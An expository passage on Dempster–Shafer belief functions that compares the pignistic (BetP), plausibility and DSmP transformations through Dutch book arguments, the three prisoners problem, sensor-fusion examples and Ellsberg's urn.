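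The transfer of a whole mass looks more natural when the mass comes from testimony. Smets returns to the witness with a reliability of 0.7 who says that the killer is male, and supposes that there are two male suspects, Phil and Tom. When the judge learns that Phil is innocent, the 0.7 that supported "Phil or Tom" now supports Tom, and the witness's reliability stays at 0.7. A Bayesian would lower it slightly, because clearing one of two men makes it a little less likely that the killer was a man, and so a little less likely that the witness was right.

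In the case of Mr. Jones, the die lets us test the odds. Suppose there are 600 such murders and the die selects Mary in 300 of them. In the other 300, the boss may choose between the men at random, by habit or on a whim.

| Murders by Peter | Cases in which Peter is innocent | Murders by Mary | Mary's share of those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 300 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 570 | 300 | 0.53 |
| 150 | 450 | 300 | 0.67 |
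| 300 | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |

Mary's share is never below one half, and it equals one half only if Peter never kills. Otherwise, someone who sells tickets on Mary at even odds whenever Peter has an alibi will lose money in the long run. Smets and Kennes are right that the figure of 2/3 requires an assumption about the boss, but the judge only needs to know that Peter is sometimes the killer to see that 1/2 is too low.

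### Why Smets thought the odds could not be exploited

Smets defended the model in a 1993 workshop paper whose title begins *No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM*. (TBM stands for the transferable belief model.) The 1994 article also argues for this conclusion, from four premises:

- At any given moment, the person's odds come from a single probability distribution on the betting frame.
- If the bookmaker will cancel a bet on Mary against Paul should Peter turn out to be guilty, Peter's innocence is only a hypothesis. The judge applies Bayes's rule to BetP, and the odds are 2 to 1 on Mary.
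- If the judge already knows that Peter is innocent, the judge applies Dempster's rule before the transformation, and the odds are even.
- A person either knows a fact or doesn't, and once the person knows it, it applies to every bet.

Smets and Kennes infer from the last premise that a bookmaker can't combine bets at 2 to 1 with bets at even odds. They also quote a 1926 essay by Frank Ramsey, who distinguished the odds a person would accept in a bet that is valid only if Q is true from the odds they would accept after learning Q. Ramsey distinguished them because learning Q might "profoundly alter" the person's "whole system of beliefs".

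The inference is sound for bets made at one time, since the judge can't be both ignorant and informed about Peter. It fails when the judge buys a ticket on Monday, learns about Peter on Tuesday and then trades again. Monday's ticket is still valid, so the bookmaker can combine prices from before and after the news.

### A sure loss over two days

The philosopher David Lewis showed how a bookmaker can profit from such a change of odds. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts, his proof applies to anyone who follows an update rule other than Bayes's rule in certain natural learning situations, and Paul Teller made it known in 1973. Paul Snow argued in 1998 that Smets's model is open to Dutch books, and Zhou and Feng agree, blaming the model's separation of betting from believing.

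Lewis's method works against the judge. Suppose the judge will learn on Tuesday whether Peter is the killer. On Monday, the bookmaker offers a ticket that pays $24 if the killer is Mary, $12 if it is Peter and nothing if it is Paul. By BetP, the ticket is worth

24 × 1/2 + 12 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/4 = $15,

and the judge buys it at that price. On Tuesday, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for $12:

| News on Tuesday | Judge's probabilities for Mary, Peter, Paul | Ticket's value to the judge | Judge's result after selling |
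|---|---|---|---|
| Peter is guilty | 0, 1, 0 | $12 | −$3 |
| Peter is innocent | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | $12 | −$3 |

The judge accepts both trades as fair and loses $3 whoever the killer is. This case differs from the guard's two tickets because the bookmaker knows no more about the murder than the judge does. Under Bayes's rule, the ticket would be worth $16 on Tuesday if Peter is innocent. The $15 that the judge paid is the average of $16 and $12, weighted by the probabilities of the two pieces of news, 3/4 and 1/4.

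The judge violates this averaging condition. If a person knows what news may arrive, today's price must be the average of the prices that would follow each possible piece of news, weighted by today's probabilities. A bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit on a ticket whose price today is above, or below, every price it could have tomorrow. The ordinary ticket on Mary comes close to this, because its value can fall but can't rise. It costs half its prize on Monday, and on Tuesday it is worth half its prize if Peter is innocent and nothing if he is guilty.

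An even simpler sure loss follows from the problem of the three prisoners, which Zhou and Feng use to motivate their own model. The authorities have chosen one of three prisoners, a, b and c, at random for execution. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free, and the jailer answers truthfully. If a is the one who will die, the jailer can name either b or c, and a has no idea how the jailer would choose. The mass function gives 1/3 to each of these sets:

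- a dies, and the jailer names b or c
- b dies, and the jailer names c
- c dies, and the jailer names b

Before the jailer answers, the probability that a will die is 1/3. If he names b, the case in which b dies is ruled out. Dempster's rule keeps all the mass of the case in which a dies, so a and c each have a 1/2 probability of dying. If he names c, a's probability is also 1/2. An observer who follows Smets would therefore accept $2 before the answer for a ticket that pays $6 if a dies, and pay $3 to buy it back afterwards, losing $1 to the bookmaker whatever the jailer says.

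No way of choosing between the answers would let the jailer make a's probability of dying 1/2 after both of them. If the jailer names b with probability q when a is going to die, a's probability of dying after hearing "b" is q/(1 + q). This is 1/2 only if q = 1, but then the answer "c" would mean that a is safe. Dividing the mass first and then applying Bayes's rule gives a a probability of 1/3 after either answer, and the bookmaker no longer profits.

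### Possible replies

Parsons discusses Snow's work in a book and, in an online list of corrections, reports Smets's response that the problem "had already been described and solved" in the 1993 paper. The premises in the 1994 article do not solve it for the judge or for the observer of the three prisoners, so a successful reply would have to restrict the bets or change the prices.

One possible restriction comes from a point that the philosopher Ian Hacking made in 1967. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* explains that a person who switches to a probability that Bayes's rule wouldn't have produced isn't necessarily exploitable, because the bookmaker has to know in advance how the person will respond to each possible piece of news. A bookmaker can't plan a loss for someone with no fixed rule, although that person may still make trades that turn out badly. This does little to protect Smets's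 model, which has a fixed rule, so a bookmaker who knows the judge's masses can calculate Tuesday's odds on Monday. The judge doesn't have to announce any conditional odds, and the bookmaker in the example uses only an ordinary price on each day.

The betting frame could also change between the bets. Smets allows different odds on different frames, and the judge has one fewer suspect to list on Tuesday. But in the three prisoners problem, the frame doesn't affect the prices, because the belief and plausibility of a's death are both 1/3 before the answer and both 1/2 after it. For the judge, a different frame could change how the men's mass divides between Peter and Paul. Monday's price for the ticket would be 12 + 12p dollars, where p is Peter's probability, and the judge would still lose if p was greater than zero.

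The judge could also try to remove the conflict by changing Monday's prices to match Tuesday's. On Tuesday, a ticket on Mary will be worth half its prize if Peter is innocent and nothing if he is guilty. BetP gives these outcomes probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so the ticket's average value is 3/8 of the prize. But the die gives Mary a chance of 1/2, so a price of 3/8 is too low. Similarly, an observer who wanted to match tomorrow's price for prisoner a would have to start at 1/2, even though the authorities chose among three prisoners at random. In both cases, a known chance fixes the price before the news, so the price after the news has to change.

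A more cautious observer might foresee the loss and avoid it by refusing the first bet, but can still lose money by trying to control their own later choices. Suppose the bookmaker announces that tomorrow, after the jailer's answer, they will sell a ticket for $2.80 that pays $6 if prisoner a dies. The observer knows that the ticket will then seem worth $3 and that they will want to buy it. By today's odds it is worth only $2 whatever the jailer says, so the observer expects to lose $0.80 by buying it. It is therefore worth paying the bookmaker, say, $0.50 today to withdraw the offer. Someone who planned to use Bayes's rule would decline the ticket tomorrow, so they would have no reason to pay.

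One can also accept the loss and deny that it shows irrationality. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) notes that the theorems about bets made at one time concern conditional probabilities, and don't establish what a person's probabilities should be after learning something. It mentions Williamson among those who accept Dutch book arguments for bets made at one time but don't think logical thought requires consistency over time. On this view, Smets can keep both BetP and Dempster's rule, but has to give up the claim that no Dutch book is possible. The 600 murders would remain a problem, because they show that the judge's odds after the news are wrong on average, even if the judge makes no bets before it.

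Zhou and Feng repair the model with their prior probabilities. When new information eliminates part of a focal set, they reduce the set's mass in proportion to the prior probability of the eliminated part. With equal priors for Peter and Paul, the alibi cuts the mass of 0.5 on the two men to 0.25 on Paul. Rescaling gives Mary 2/3, the same answer as dividing the mass first and then using Bayes's rule. Zhou and Feng prove that, in their model, conditioning before the transformation gives the same answer in general as conditioning after it. Normalized plausibility also removes the discrepancy, by changing the transformation so that it agrees with Dempster's rule. Zhou and Feng's method removes the judge's sure loss, but the judge must now supply a prior for Peter and Paul, and the mass on a set no longer passes in full to the remaining suspects.

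## The plausibility transformation and other rivals

Equal division and Dempster's rule don't fit together, which is why the judge and the prisoner's observer lose money. Normalized plausibility fits Dempster's rule exactly. Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, call it the plausibility transformation and argue that it should replace BetP. Each element gets a probability in proportion to its plausibility:

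PlP(ω) = Pl({ω}) / Σ Pl({ω′}), over all ω′ in Ω.

The investor's probabilities are then about (0.50, 0.28, 0.22), so the ticket on ω2 is worth more than the ticket on ω3, while under BetP they are worth the same. The plausibility transformation gives mass that supports ω3 alone no more weight than mass that ω3 shares with other scenarios.

Voorbraak proposed the plausibility rule in 1989 as a computational shortcut. A frame with 30 elements has over a billion subsets, and Dempster's rule may have to assign a mass to each, while the plausibility rule needs only 30 numbers. Cobb and Shenoy go further and regard the result as a probability model equivalent to the belief function, rather than an approximation to it.

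### Why the rule fits Dempster's rule

When Dempster's rule intersects a focal set B of one source with a focal set C of the other, the result contains ω exactly when both B and C do. Before rescaling, the combined plausibility of ω is therefore

Σ m1(B) m2(C), over all B and C that contain ω = Pl1({ω}) × Pl2({ω}).

Rescaling divides every plausibility by the same number, which doesn't change the probabilities we get by normalizing. So each element's final probability is proportional to the product of its plausibilities from the two sources. We get the same result if we transform each source first, multiply the two probabilities of each element and rescale. Bayes's rule combines a prior with a likelihood in the same way.

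BetP doesn't have this property. Suppose an independent adviser with a reliability of 0.5 tells the investor that ω2 will occur. The adviser's report has mass 0.5 on {ω2} and 0.5 on Ω, so its plausibilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying them by the investor's 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 gives 0.45, 0.5 and 0.2, which we then normalize. With BetP, the order matters:

| Method | ω1 | ω2 | ω3 |
|---|---|---|---|
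| Plausibility rule, in either order | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.174 |
| Combine the evidence, then BetP | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.133 |
| BetP for each source, then multiply | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

Daniel (2005), in *On Probabilistic Transformations of Belief Functions*, proves that no other rule fits Dempster's rule in this way if it also leaves a belief function unchanged when it is already a probability. The proof uses the uniform distribution U. Combining U with a mass function m by Dempster's rule gives the normalized plausibilities of m, because U puts equal mass on each element and the part that survives is proportional to the element's plausibility. Combining U with a probability changes nothing. If ⊕ stands for Dempster's rule and T is any transformation with both properties, then

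T(m) = T(m) ⊕ U = T(m) ⊕ T(U) = T(m ⊕ U) = T(PlP(m)) = PlP(m).

Cobb and Shenoy conjectured that the plausibility rule is the only one with four properties, all about combining evidence. The conjecture is false as stated, because a rule that uses the squares of the plausibilities also has all four. That rule would turn a known probability of 0.6 into 0.69, so uniqueness requires the condition that a rule leave probabilities unchanged.

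Daniel's proof also shows that using the plausibility rule amounts to treating a uniform prior over the whole frame as one more independent source of evidence. The rule therefore relies on the principle of insufficient reason, as BetP does, but applies it once to the whole frame rather than inside each focal set.

### Seventy possibilities

Smets devised an example to discredit the plausibility rule, and Cobb and Shenoy turned it against BetP. There are 70 possibilities, and a report yields the masses

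m({x1}) = 0.30, m({x2}) = 0.01, m({x2, …, x70}) = 0.69.

BetP gives 0.30 to x1, 0.02 to x2 and 0.01 to each of the others, so x1 is fifteen times as probable as x2. The plausibilities are 0.30 for x1, 0.70 for x2 and 0.69 for each of the others. The plausibility rule divides each by their sum, 47.92, which gives x1 only about 0.006, x2 about 0.015 and each of the others about 0.014.

Now suppose that several independent reports all have these same masses. Cobb and Shenoy point out that after about 500 of them, Dempster's rule puts nearly all the mass on {x2}. The table compares three ways of computing the probabilities of x1 and x2:

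| Number of reports | Combine, then BetP | Plausibility rule | BetP for each report, then multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 and 0.020 | 0.006 and 0.015 | 0.300 and 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.155 and 0.036 | 0.003 and 0.015 | 0.926 and 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.033 and 0.067 | 0.001 and 0.015 | 1.000 and 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.000 and 0.766 | 0.000 and 0.058 | 1.000 and 0.000 |
| 500 | 0.000 and 0.999 | 0.000 and 0.951 | 1.000 and 0.000 |

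Cobb and Shenoy conclude that BetP is inconsistent with Dempster's rule, since multiplying the pignistic probabilities leads to certainty about x1, while combining the masses leads to certainty about x2. But Smets combines the masses before computing BetP, which then favours x2 from the fourth report onwards. Cobb and Shenoy find this reply unsatisfactory because people start to act before they have gathered all their evidence, and their decisions affect what they learn next, so inference and choice can't be separated.

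The first column is still odd. Without any report, BetP gives x1 a probability of 1/70, or about 0.014. The first report raises this to 0.30, and every further report of the same kind lowers it, though a report of 0.30 can't be evidence both for x1 and against it.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, help to explain this. They derive the conditions under which various rules for combining two numbers give the correct probability. Suppose two sources report accurate probabilities with odds o1 and o2, both started from the same prior π, and their evidence is independent whether the claim is true or false. The correct combined odds are then

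o1 × o2 × (1 − π) / π.

Each report gives x1 a probability of 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7. If both sources started from a prior of 1/2 for x1, each report counts against x1, and the combined probability is 0.155, as in the first column. If both started from 1/70, each report counts strongly in favour of x1, and the combined probability is 0.93, as in the last column. Using Dempster's rule here in effect makes the first assumption. Someone who thinks of 0.30 as a large probability for one possibility among 70 is making the second assumption and shouldn't use Dempster's rule to combine the reports.

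### The price of compatibility

The plausibility rule gives x1 a probability of 0.006, although its belief and plausibility are both 0.30. No mass connects x1 with any other possibility, so a transformation has nothing left to settle about x1. If we merge x2 to x70 into the single possibility "not x1", the plausibility rule also gives x1 a probability of 0.30. The probability falls to 0.006 on the longer list because the rule counts nearly the full 0.69 separately for each of the 69 other possibilities. BetP also depends on the list, but here it gives x1 a probability of 0.30 on both.

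Cobb and Shenoy report a case of this kind themselves. It has two variables, V with three values and G with two, and focal sets that link them. If they drop V before applying the plausibility rule, the first value of G has a probability of 0.588. If they apply the rule to the pairs of values and then sum over V, the probability is 0.625. BetP gives 0.65 both ways in this example, though its two results can differ in others.

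More evidence doesn't always make the two rules agree. In another of their examples, repeated combination leads to a mass of 0.5 on {h1} and 0.5 on {h2, h3, h4}. BetP gives h1 a probability of 1/2. The plausibility rule gives each of the four possibilities 1/4, so h1's probability is half its degree of belief, however many reports arrive.

Cobb and Shenoy answer that a probability has to lie between belief and plausibility only if these are bounds on some true but unknown probability. They reject that reading because it conflicts with Dempster's rule, though they accept BetP as the proper transformation for people who hold it. Their reply has some force where a focal set's mass is undivided, but it is weaker where the evidence already supplies a definite chance, as in the murder of Mr. Jones. The die selects Mary half the time, but the plausibilities of Mary, Peter and Paul are all 0.5, so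 the plausibility rule gives each of them 1/3. Suppose someone uses that probability to set the price of a ticket that pays $1 if Mary is selected. Over 600 murders, selling one ticket each time will bring in about $200 and pay out about $300.

Cobb and Shenoy reply that a similar argument works against BetP, because if the boss always prefers Peter to Paul, anyone betting on Mary against Peter at 2 to 1 would be ruined. But to exploit BetP, the bookmaker must know the boss's habits, which the judge doesn't, while exploiting the plausibility rule requires knowing only the chances of the die, which the judge knows too.

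The three prisoners problem shows the same trade-off. Under the plausibility rule, prisoner a's probability of dying is 1/2 both before and after the jailer's answer, so the bookmaker can no longer profit from a change in price. But the correct probability before the answer is 1/3.

Daniel's theorem implies that the trade-off is unavoidable. The only transformation that is compatible with Dempster's rule and leaves probabilities unchanged sometimes gives values outside the interval between belief and plausibility. It also isn't linear, so it can't keep combined bets consistent in the way Smets required.

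### What an unreliable source does when it fails

Which rule gives better odds often depends on how a source behaves when it is unreliable. Suppose a witness with a reliability of 0.9 names one of 100 suspects. The mass is 0.9 on that suspect and 0.1 on the whole list. BetP gives the suspect 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.901, while the plausibility rule gives 1/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 0.092. (Daniel states that the plausibility rule respects the interval whenever every focal set is a single element or the whole frame, but this case is a counterexample.)

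Each answer is correct for a different kind of witness, if all suspects are equally likely to be guilty beforehand. One kind, when unreliable, picks a name at random from the list. The chance of hearing this suspect's name is then 0.901 if the suspect is guilty and 0.001 if not, and Bayes's rule gives 0.901, as BetP does. The other kind, when unreliable, names this suspect out of a grudge, whoever is guilty. The chance of hearing the name is then 1 if the suspect is guilty and 0.1 if not, and Bayes's rule gives 0.092. The belief function is the same for both kinds of witness.

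The same question determines the result in an example with 30 sensors, which Cobb and Shenoy take from Delmotte and Smets. The sensors classify a target as friend or foe. Eleven sensors each work with probability 0.99; ten of them indicate a friend and one a foe. The other nineteen each work with probability 0.90; one indicates a friend and eighteen a foe. Nobody knows how a broken sensor's reading relates to the target.

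| Method | Odds from a better sensor | Odds from a weaker sensor | Probability of a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, or the plausibility rule | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 |
| BetP for each sensor, then multiply | 199 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 0.082 |

Cobb and Shenoy present the reversal as evidence against BetP. But if broken sensors give random readings, a better sensor is right with probability 0.995, so its odds are 199 to 1 and the target is probably a foe. Odds of 100 to 1 are correct only if a broken sensor would always have given the observed reading. Smets would also conclude that the target is probably a friend, because he would combine the sensors by Dempster's rule before applying BetP. If failures are random, all three are wrong, and the error comes from combining the sensors by Dempster's rule, not from either transformation.

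The plausibility rule does best with statistical evidence, where plausibilities can represent likelihoods. Cinicioglu (2014), in *Decision Making with Consonant Belief Functions*, considers three missiles of the same unknown type. The defences stop each missile with probability 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, depending on the type. They stop two and miss one. The likelihoods are 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 for the first type, 0.125 for the second and 0.063 for the third. The plausibility rule gives probabilities of 0.439, 0.373 and 0.188, the same as Bayes's rule with equal priors.

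BetP gives the first type 0.488 if Cinicioglu combines the observations by Dempster's rule, and 0.503 under an alternative rule that Peter Walley proposed for statistical evidence. The plausibility rule gives 0.439 under both, because the two combination rules treat single elements alike. This also suggests the best defence of using the plausibility rule for bets, which is that someone who accepts a uniform prior and regards the plausibilities as likelihoods can use the rule as an ordinary Bayesian would, even though Cobb and Shenoy's four properties don't involve bets or utilities.

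### Dividing mass in proportion to support

Other rivals keep each focal set's mass inside the set, as BetP does, but divide it unequally. J. J. Sudano proposed several such rules in the early 2000s. One divides the mass in proportion to the elements' individual masses. For the investor, the 0.2 on {ω1, ω2} then goes entirely to ω1, since ω2 has no mass of its own, and the 0.3 on Ω goes to ω1 and ω3 in the ratio 4 to 1. Scenario ω2 gets probability zero, although half the mass is compatible with it. The rule also fails when no element of a focal set has any mass of its own, because it then divides by zero.

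Dezert and Smarandache (2008), in *A new probabilistic transformation of belief mass assignment*, repair this with a small positive number ε, which they add to the mass of every element before computing the proportions. On an ordinary frame, their rule, called DSmP, is

DSmP(ω) = m({ω}) + Σ m(A) × (m({ω}) + ε) / (M(A) + ε|A|),

where the sum runs over all focal sets A that contain ω and at least one other element, and M(A) is the total mass that the elements of A have on their own. A very large ε makes the shares almost equal, as in BetP. Dezert and Smarandache recommend a very small one, such as 0.001.

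They judge the result by its probabilistic information content, or PIC, a score that Sudano introduced:

PIC(P) = 1 + Σ P(ω) log2 P(ω) / log2 n, over all ω in Ω,

where n is the number of possibilities. The score is 0 for a uniform distribution and 1 when a single possibility has probability 1. These are the scores for the investor:

| Rule | ω1 | ω2 | ω3 | PIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rule | 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.222 | 0.06 |
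| BetP | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.14 |
| Shares in proportion to plausibility | 0.679 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.23 |
| DSmP with ε = 0.001 | 0.839 | 0.001 | 0.160 | 0.59 |
| Shares in proportion to own mass | 0.840 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.60 |
| Highest score in the credal set | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.70 |

Dezert and Smarandache want high PIC scores because automated systems often act when a probability passes a threshold, which happens sooner when the distribution is concentrated. But PIC depends only on the distribution, not on the evidence or on what turns out to be true, so a rule that put all its probability on an element chosen at random would always score 1.

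One of Dezert and Smarandache's examples shows the danger. The masses are 0.4 on {A} and 0.6 on {A, B}, as when a witness with a reliability of 0.4 names one of two suspects. BetP gives A a probability of 0.7, which is correct if the suspects are equally likely beforehand and an unreliable witness guesses at random. DSmP gives A 0.9985 with ε = 0.001 and 0.9 with ε = 0.1, and nothing in the evidence favours one value of ε over another. Dezert and Smarandache concede that the highest score isn't the best answer here, since ε = 0 would give B nothing and B should get part of the shared mass, but they don't explain why it should get only 0.0015.

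Scoring stated probabilities against outcomes penalizes this kind of overconfidence. Tammet and colleagues imagine a bettor who divides all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the stated probabilities, at even odds. If the stated probability of the true outcome is q, the money is multiplied by 2q. Suppose A is guilty in 70 per cent of such cases. In the long run, a bettor who states 0.7 gains about 9 per cent per case. One who states 0.9985 loses about 72 per cent per case, because each error leaves only 0.3 per cent of the money.

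Han, Dezert and colleagues (2010), in *Is Entropy Enough to Evaluate the Probability Transformation Approach of Belief Function?*, tested PIC by searching the credal set for the distribution with the highest score. With masses of 0.1000001 on one possibility, 0.1 on the other and the rest on both together, the search gives the first a probability of about 0.9 because its mass is larger by one ten-millionth. With mass 1/3 on each pair from three possibilities, six distributions tie for the highest score. Each assigns 2/3, 1/3 and 0 to the possibilities in some order, although the evidence is the same for all three.

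Han and colleagues conclude that PIC can't be the only criterion, but still recommend DSmP as a compromise between a high score and a risky decision. Later work modified both the measure and the rule. *Evaluation of probability transformations of belief functions* (2016) combines PIC with a measure of distance from the original evidence. In *Hierarchical DSmP transformation*, Dezert, Han and colleagues pass mass down step by step from larger focal sets to smaller ones, aiming for a score that is "high but not exaggerated". Neither change justifies giving an element with some support of its own most of the mass it shares with others. The mass on {A, B} represents evidence that doesn't favour A over B, and the support for A alone is already counted in m({A}).

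### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Daniel compares the rules by what they preserve:

| Rule | Agrees with mixing by known chances | Agrees with Dempster's rule | Always between belief and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plausibility rule | No | Yes | No |
| Shares in proportion to own mass or plausibility | No | No | Yes |

One of Sudano's rules can give a probability outside the interval between belief and plausibility. It pools all the undivided mass and spreads it in proportion to plausibility. With masses of 0.1 on each of a, b and c and 0.7 on {a, b}, it moves some of the mass on {a, b} to c, giving c a probability of 0.141 although its plausibility is only 0.1.

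Daniel concludes that Smets is right within his own assumptions, and so are Cobb and Shenoy within theirs. He recommends BetP for betting, and the plausibility rule for probabilities that will later be combined with others by Dempster's rule.

Tammet and colleagues describe a situation in which BetP gives exactly the right probability. One source supports a claim and another opposes it. Each has a known chance of holding decisive evidence, 0.8 for the supporter and 0.3 for the opponent, and a source with decisive evidence is always right. They can't both have it, so the simulation discards those cases, as Dempster's rule does. Only the supporter has decisive evidence with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, only the opponent with 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and neither with 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. When neither has it, a fair coin decides whether the claim is true. BetP is (0.56 + 0.07)/0.76, or about 0.829, and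 the claim was true in 82.9 per cent of the simulated cases.

The plausibility rule gives 0.778 for the same masses, which would be correct if the claim were true in only 22 per cent of the undecided cases. BetP succeeds in this example because the fair coin divides those cases equally. The simulation confirms that BetP is exact under equal division, but anyone who uses it elsewhere needs a reason to think that the undecided cases divide equally there too.

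Anyone who follows Daniel's advice may also need one probability for betting and another for reporting. The investor would bet on ω1 at 0.6 but report 0.5 to a colleague who plans to combine several reports. The colleague can't recover the masses from either number, so passing on the belief function itself is safer whenever more evidence may arrive.

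## Ignorance and ambiguity that a single probability cannot show

Different states of knowledge can lead to the same BetP, as with the fair die and the die of unknown bias. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from an urn that holds only red, black and yellow balls. A bettor may know that there are equal numbers of each colour. In a problem that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, the bettor knows only that one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Or the bettor may know nothing about the numbers.

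| Urn | Masses | BetP of each colour | Belief and plausibility of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known even split | 1/3 on each colour | 1/3 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| Ellsberg's urn | 1/3 on {red}, 2/3 on {black, yellow} | 1/3 | 0 and 2/3 |
| Unknown urn | 1 on the whole frame | 1/3 | 0 and 1 |

BetP gives a ticket on black the same value for all three urns. But the true chance of black is exactly 1/3 for the evenly split urn, while it could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for Ellsberg's urn and anywhere from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. Decision theorists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the probabilities are not given.

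### Belief functions with the same BetP

Belief functions with the same pignistic probabilities (BetP) are called isopignistic. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure*, also require them to have the same mass on the empty set. In one of their examples, two mass functions both give three possibilities the same probabilities, about 0.43, 0.30 and 0.27. But one assigns a mass of 0.18 to the whole frame, which leaves that mass uncommitted, while the other assigns 0.795.

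Many belief functions share the same BetP. With three possibilities and no mass on the empty set, a belief function has seven masses that must add up to one, so six can vary freely. Fixing BetP adds two constraints, which leaves four free. With ten possibilities, 1,013 remain free.

Zhou and colleagues describe a way to move through such a set without changing the bets. They take some mass from a focal set and divide it equally among the subsets that leave out exactly one of its elements. For the unknown urn, the mass on all three colours becomes 1/3 on each pair. Dividing each pair's mass the same way then puts 1/3 on each colour, which is the known even split. BetP stays at 1/3 per colour throughout, because every element of a focal set loses and regains the same share. The steps are also reversible, so the same bets are compatible with anything from full knowledge of the proportions to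 none.

### Recovering beliefs from betting rates

If an observer sees only a person's betting rates, which belief function should they attribute to that person? Dubois, Prade and Smets (2007) choose the least informative one that has those rates as its BetP. They prove that there is only one, and that its focal sets are nested, each inside the next. To find it, list the possibilities from the most to the least probable, with probabilities p1 ≥ p2 ≥ … ≥ pn, and set pn+1 = 0. The masses are then

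m({ω1, …, ωi}) = i × (pi − pi+1), for each i from 1 to n.

The investor's betting rates are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The formula gives a mass of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 on {ω1}, 2 × 0 = 0 on {ω1, ω2} and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 on the whole frame. Equal division of these masses leads back to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They are less committed than the masses the investor started with:

| Scenario | Investor's belief and plausibility | Recovered belief and plausibility |
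|---|---|---|
| ω1 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.4 and 1 |
| ω2 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.6 |
| ω3 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0 and 0.6 |

A short argument shows that no belief function with the same BetP can give any possibility a higher plausibility than the recovered one does. The plausibility of x is the total mass of the focal sets that contain x. Each of those masses consists of equal shares, one for every element y of the set. Now collect the shares that belong to a particular y. They are part of the probability of y, and since x receives an equal share from each of the same sets, they also can't exceed the probability of x. Adding up over all y gives

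Pl({x}) ≤ Σ min(p(x), p(y)), over all y in Ω.

The nested belief function reaches this limit for every x. For ω2, the limit is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

Dubois and colleagues call the result the "least biased representation" of the person's knowledge that fits the bets. It is cautious, since it attributes no more knowledge to the person than the bets require, but it can be far from what the person believes. Betting rates of 1/3 per colour always lead to the vacuous mass function, so the method treats someone who has counted the balls and found equal numbers as completely ignorant.

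More bets can narrow the possibilities if they use different lists. Suppose the black balls may be matt or glossy, in unknown proportions, and the bettor lists matt black and glossy black separately. The total probability of black stays at 1/3 for the even split, but rises to 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for Ellsberg's urn and to 1/2 for the unknown urn. An observer who sees these prices can tell the three states of knowledge apart. This works only if the bettor recomputes BetP for every list, and few people would pay more for a ticket on black just because black balls come in two finishes.

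### Ellsberg's four bets

Ellsberg's urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The bettor first chooses between a ticket that pays $100 on red and one that pays $100 on black, then between a ticket that pays $100 on "red or yellow" and one that pays $100 on "black or yellow".

| Ticket | Mass on a win | Mass on a loss | Mass on {win, lose} | BetP of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
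| Black | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Under BetP, both choices are ties. Ellsberg found that people often prefer red to black, and that the same people prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the ticket with known odds.

This pattern is consistent with BetP, since a tie permits either choice, but BetP can't explain a firm preference. If the black ticket paid $101, a person using BetP would have to take it, while someone who dislikes unknown odds would still choose red.

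No other single probability fits both preferences either. Preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). The second choice is the first with yellow added to both tickets. Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility include the "sure-thing principle", by which a change that affects both options equally shouldn't reverse a preference. Ellsberg's problem is therefore an objection to betting by any fixed probability, not to equal shares in particular.

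The preference for known odds may also be weaker than commonly thought. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with ten red balls and twenty that were black or white to find the points at which people were indifferent between the risky and the ambiguous bets. The principle of insufficient reason predicted the choices substantially better than its rivals, and aversion to ambiguity was a secondary effect. For this urn, BetP gives the same odds as that principle.

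### One red ball

The rules differ more clearly for another urn, because its number of balls can vary. *Ambiguity Aversion and a Decision-Theoretic Framework Using Belief Functions* (Jiroušek and Shenoy, 2017) describes an urn with n balls, exactly one of which is red. The others may be blue, green, orange, white or yellow, in any combination. The bettor names a colour and wins $100 if the ball drawn has that colour. The masses are 1/n on {red} and (n − 1)/n on the set of the other five colours.

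If we divide the second mass equally among the five colours, each gets (n − 1)/(5n). This equals the probability of red when n is 6 and exceeds it when there are 7 or more balls. If we divide the mass among outcomes instead, a bet on blue has a mass of (n − 1)/n on {win, lose}, and half of that counts as a win. Blue is then the better bet with 4 or more balls. Under the plausibility transformation, the probabilities of red and blue are in the ratio 1 to n − 1, so blue is the better bet with 3 or more balls.

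Jiroušek and Shenoy asked students and researchers this question in conversation on several occasions. Everyone chose red with up to 7 balls. Most stopped choosing it at 8 or 9, a few still chose it at 10 or 11, and nobody chose it when n was large enough. This was not a controlled experiment, and many of the people knew expected utility theory. Still, BetP over colours comes within a ball or two of where most of them stopped choosing red, while the other two calculations are far off.

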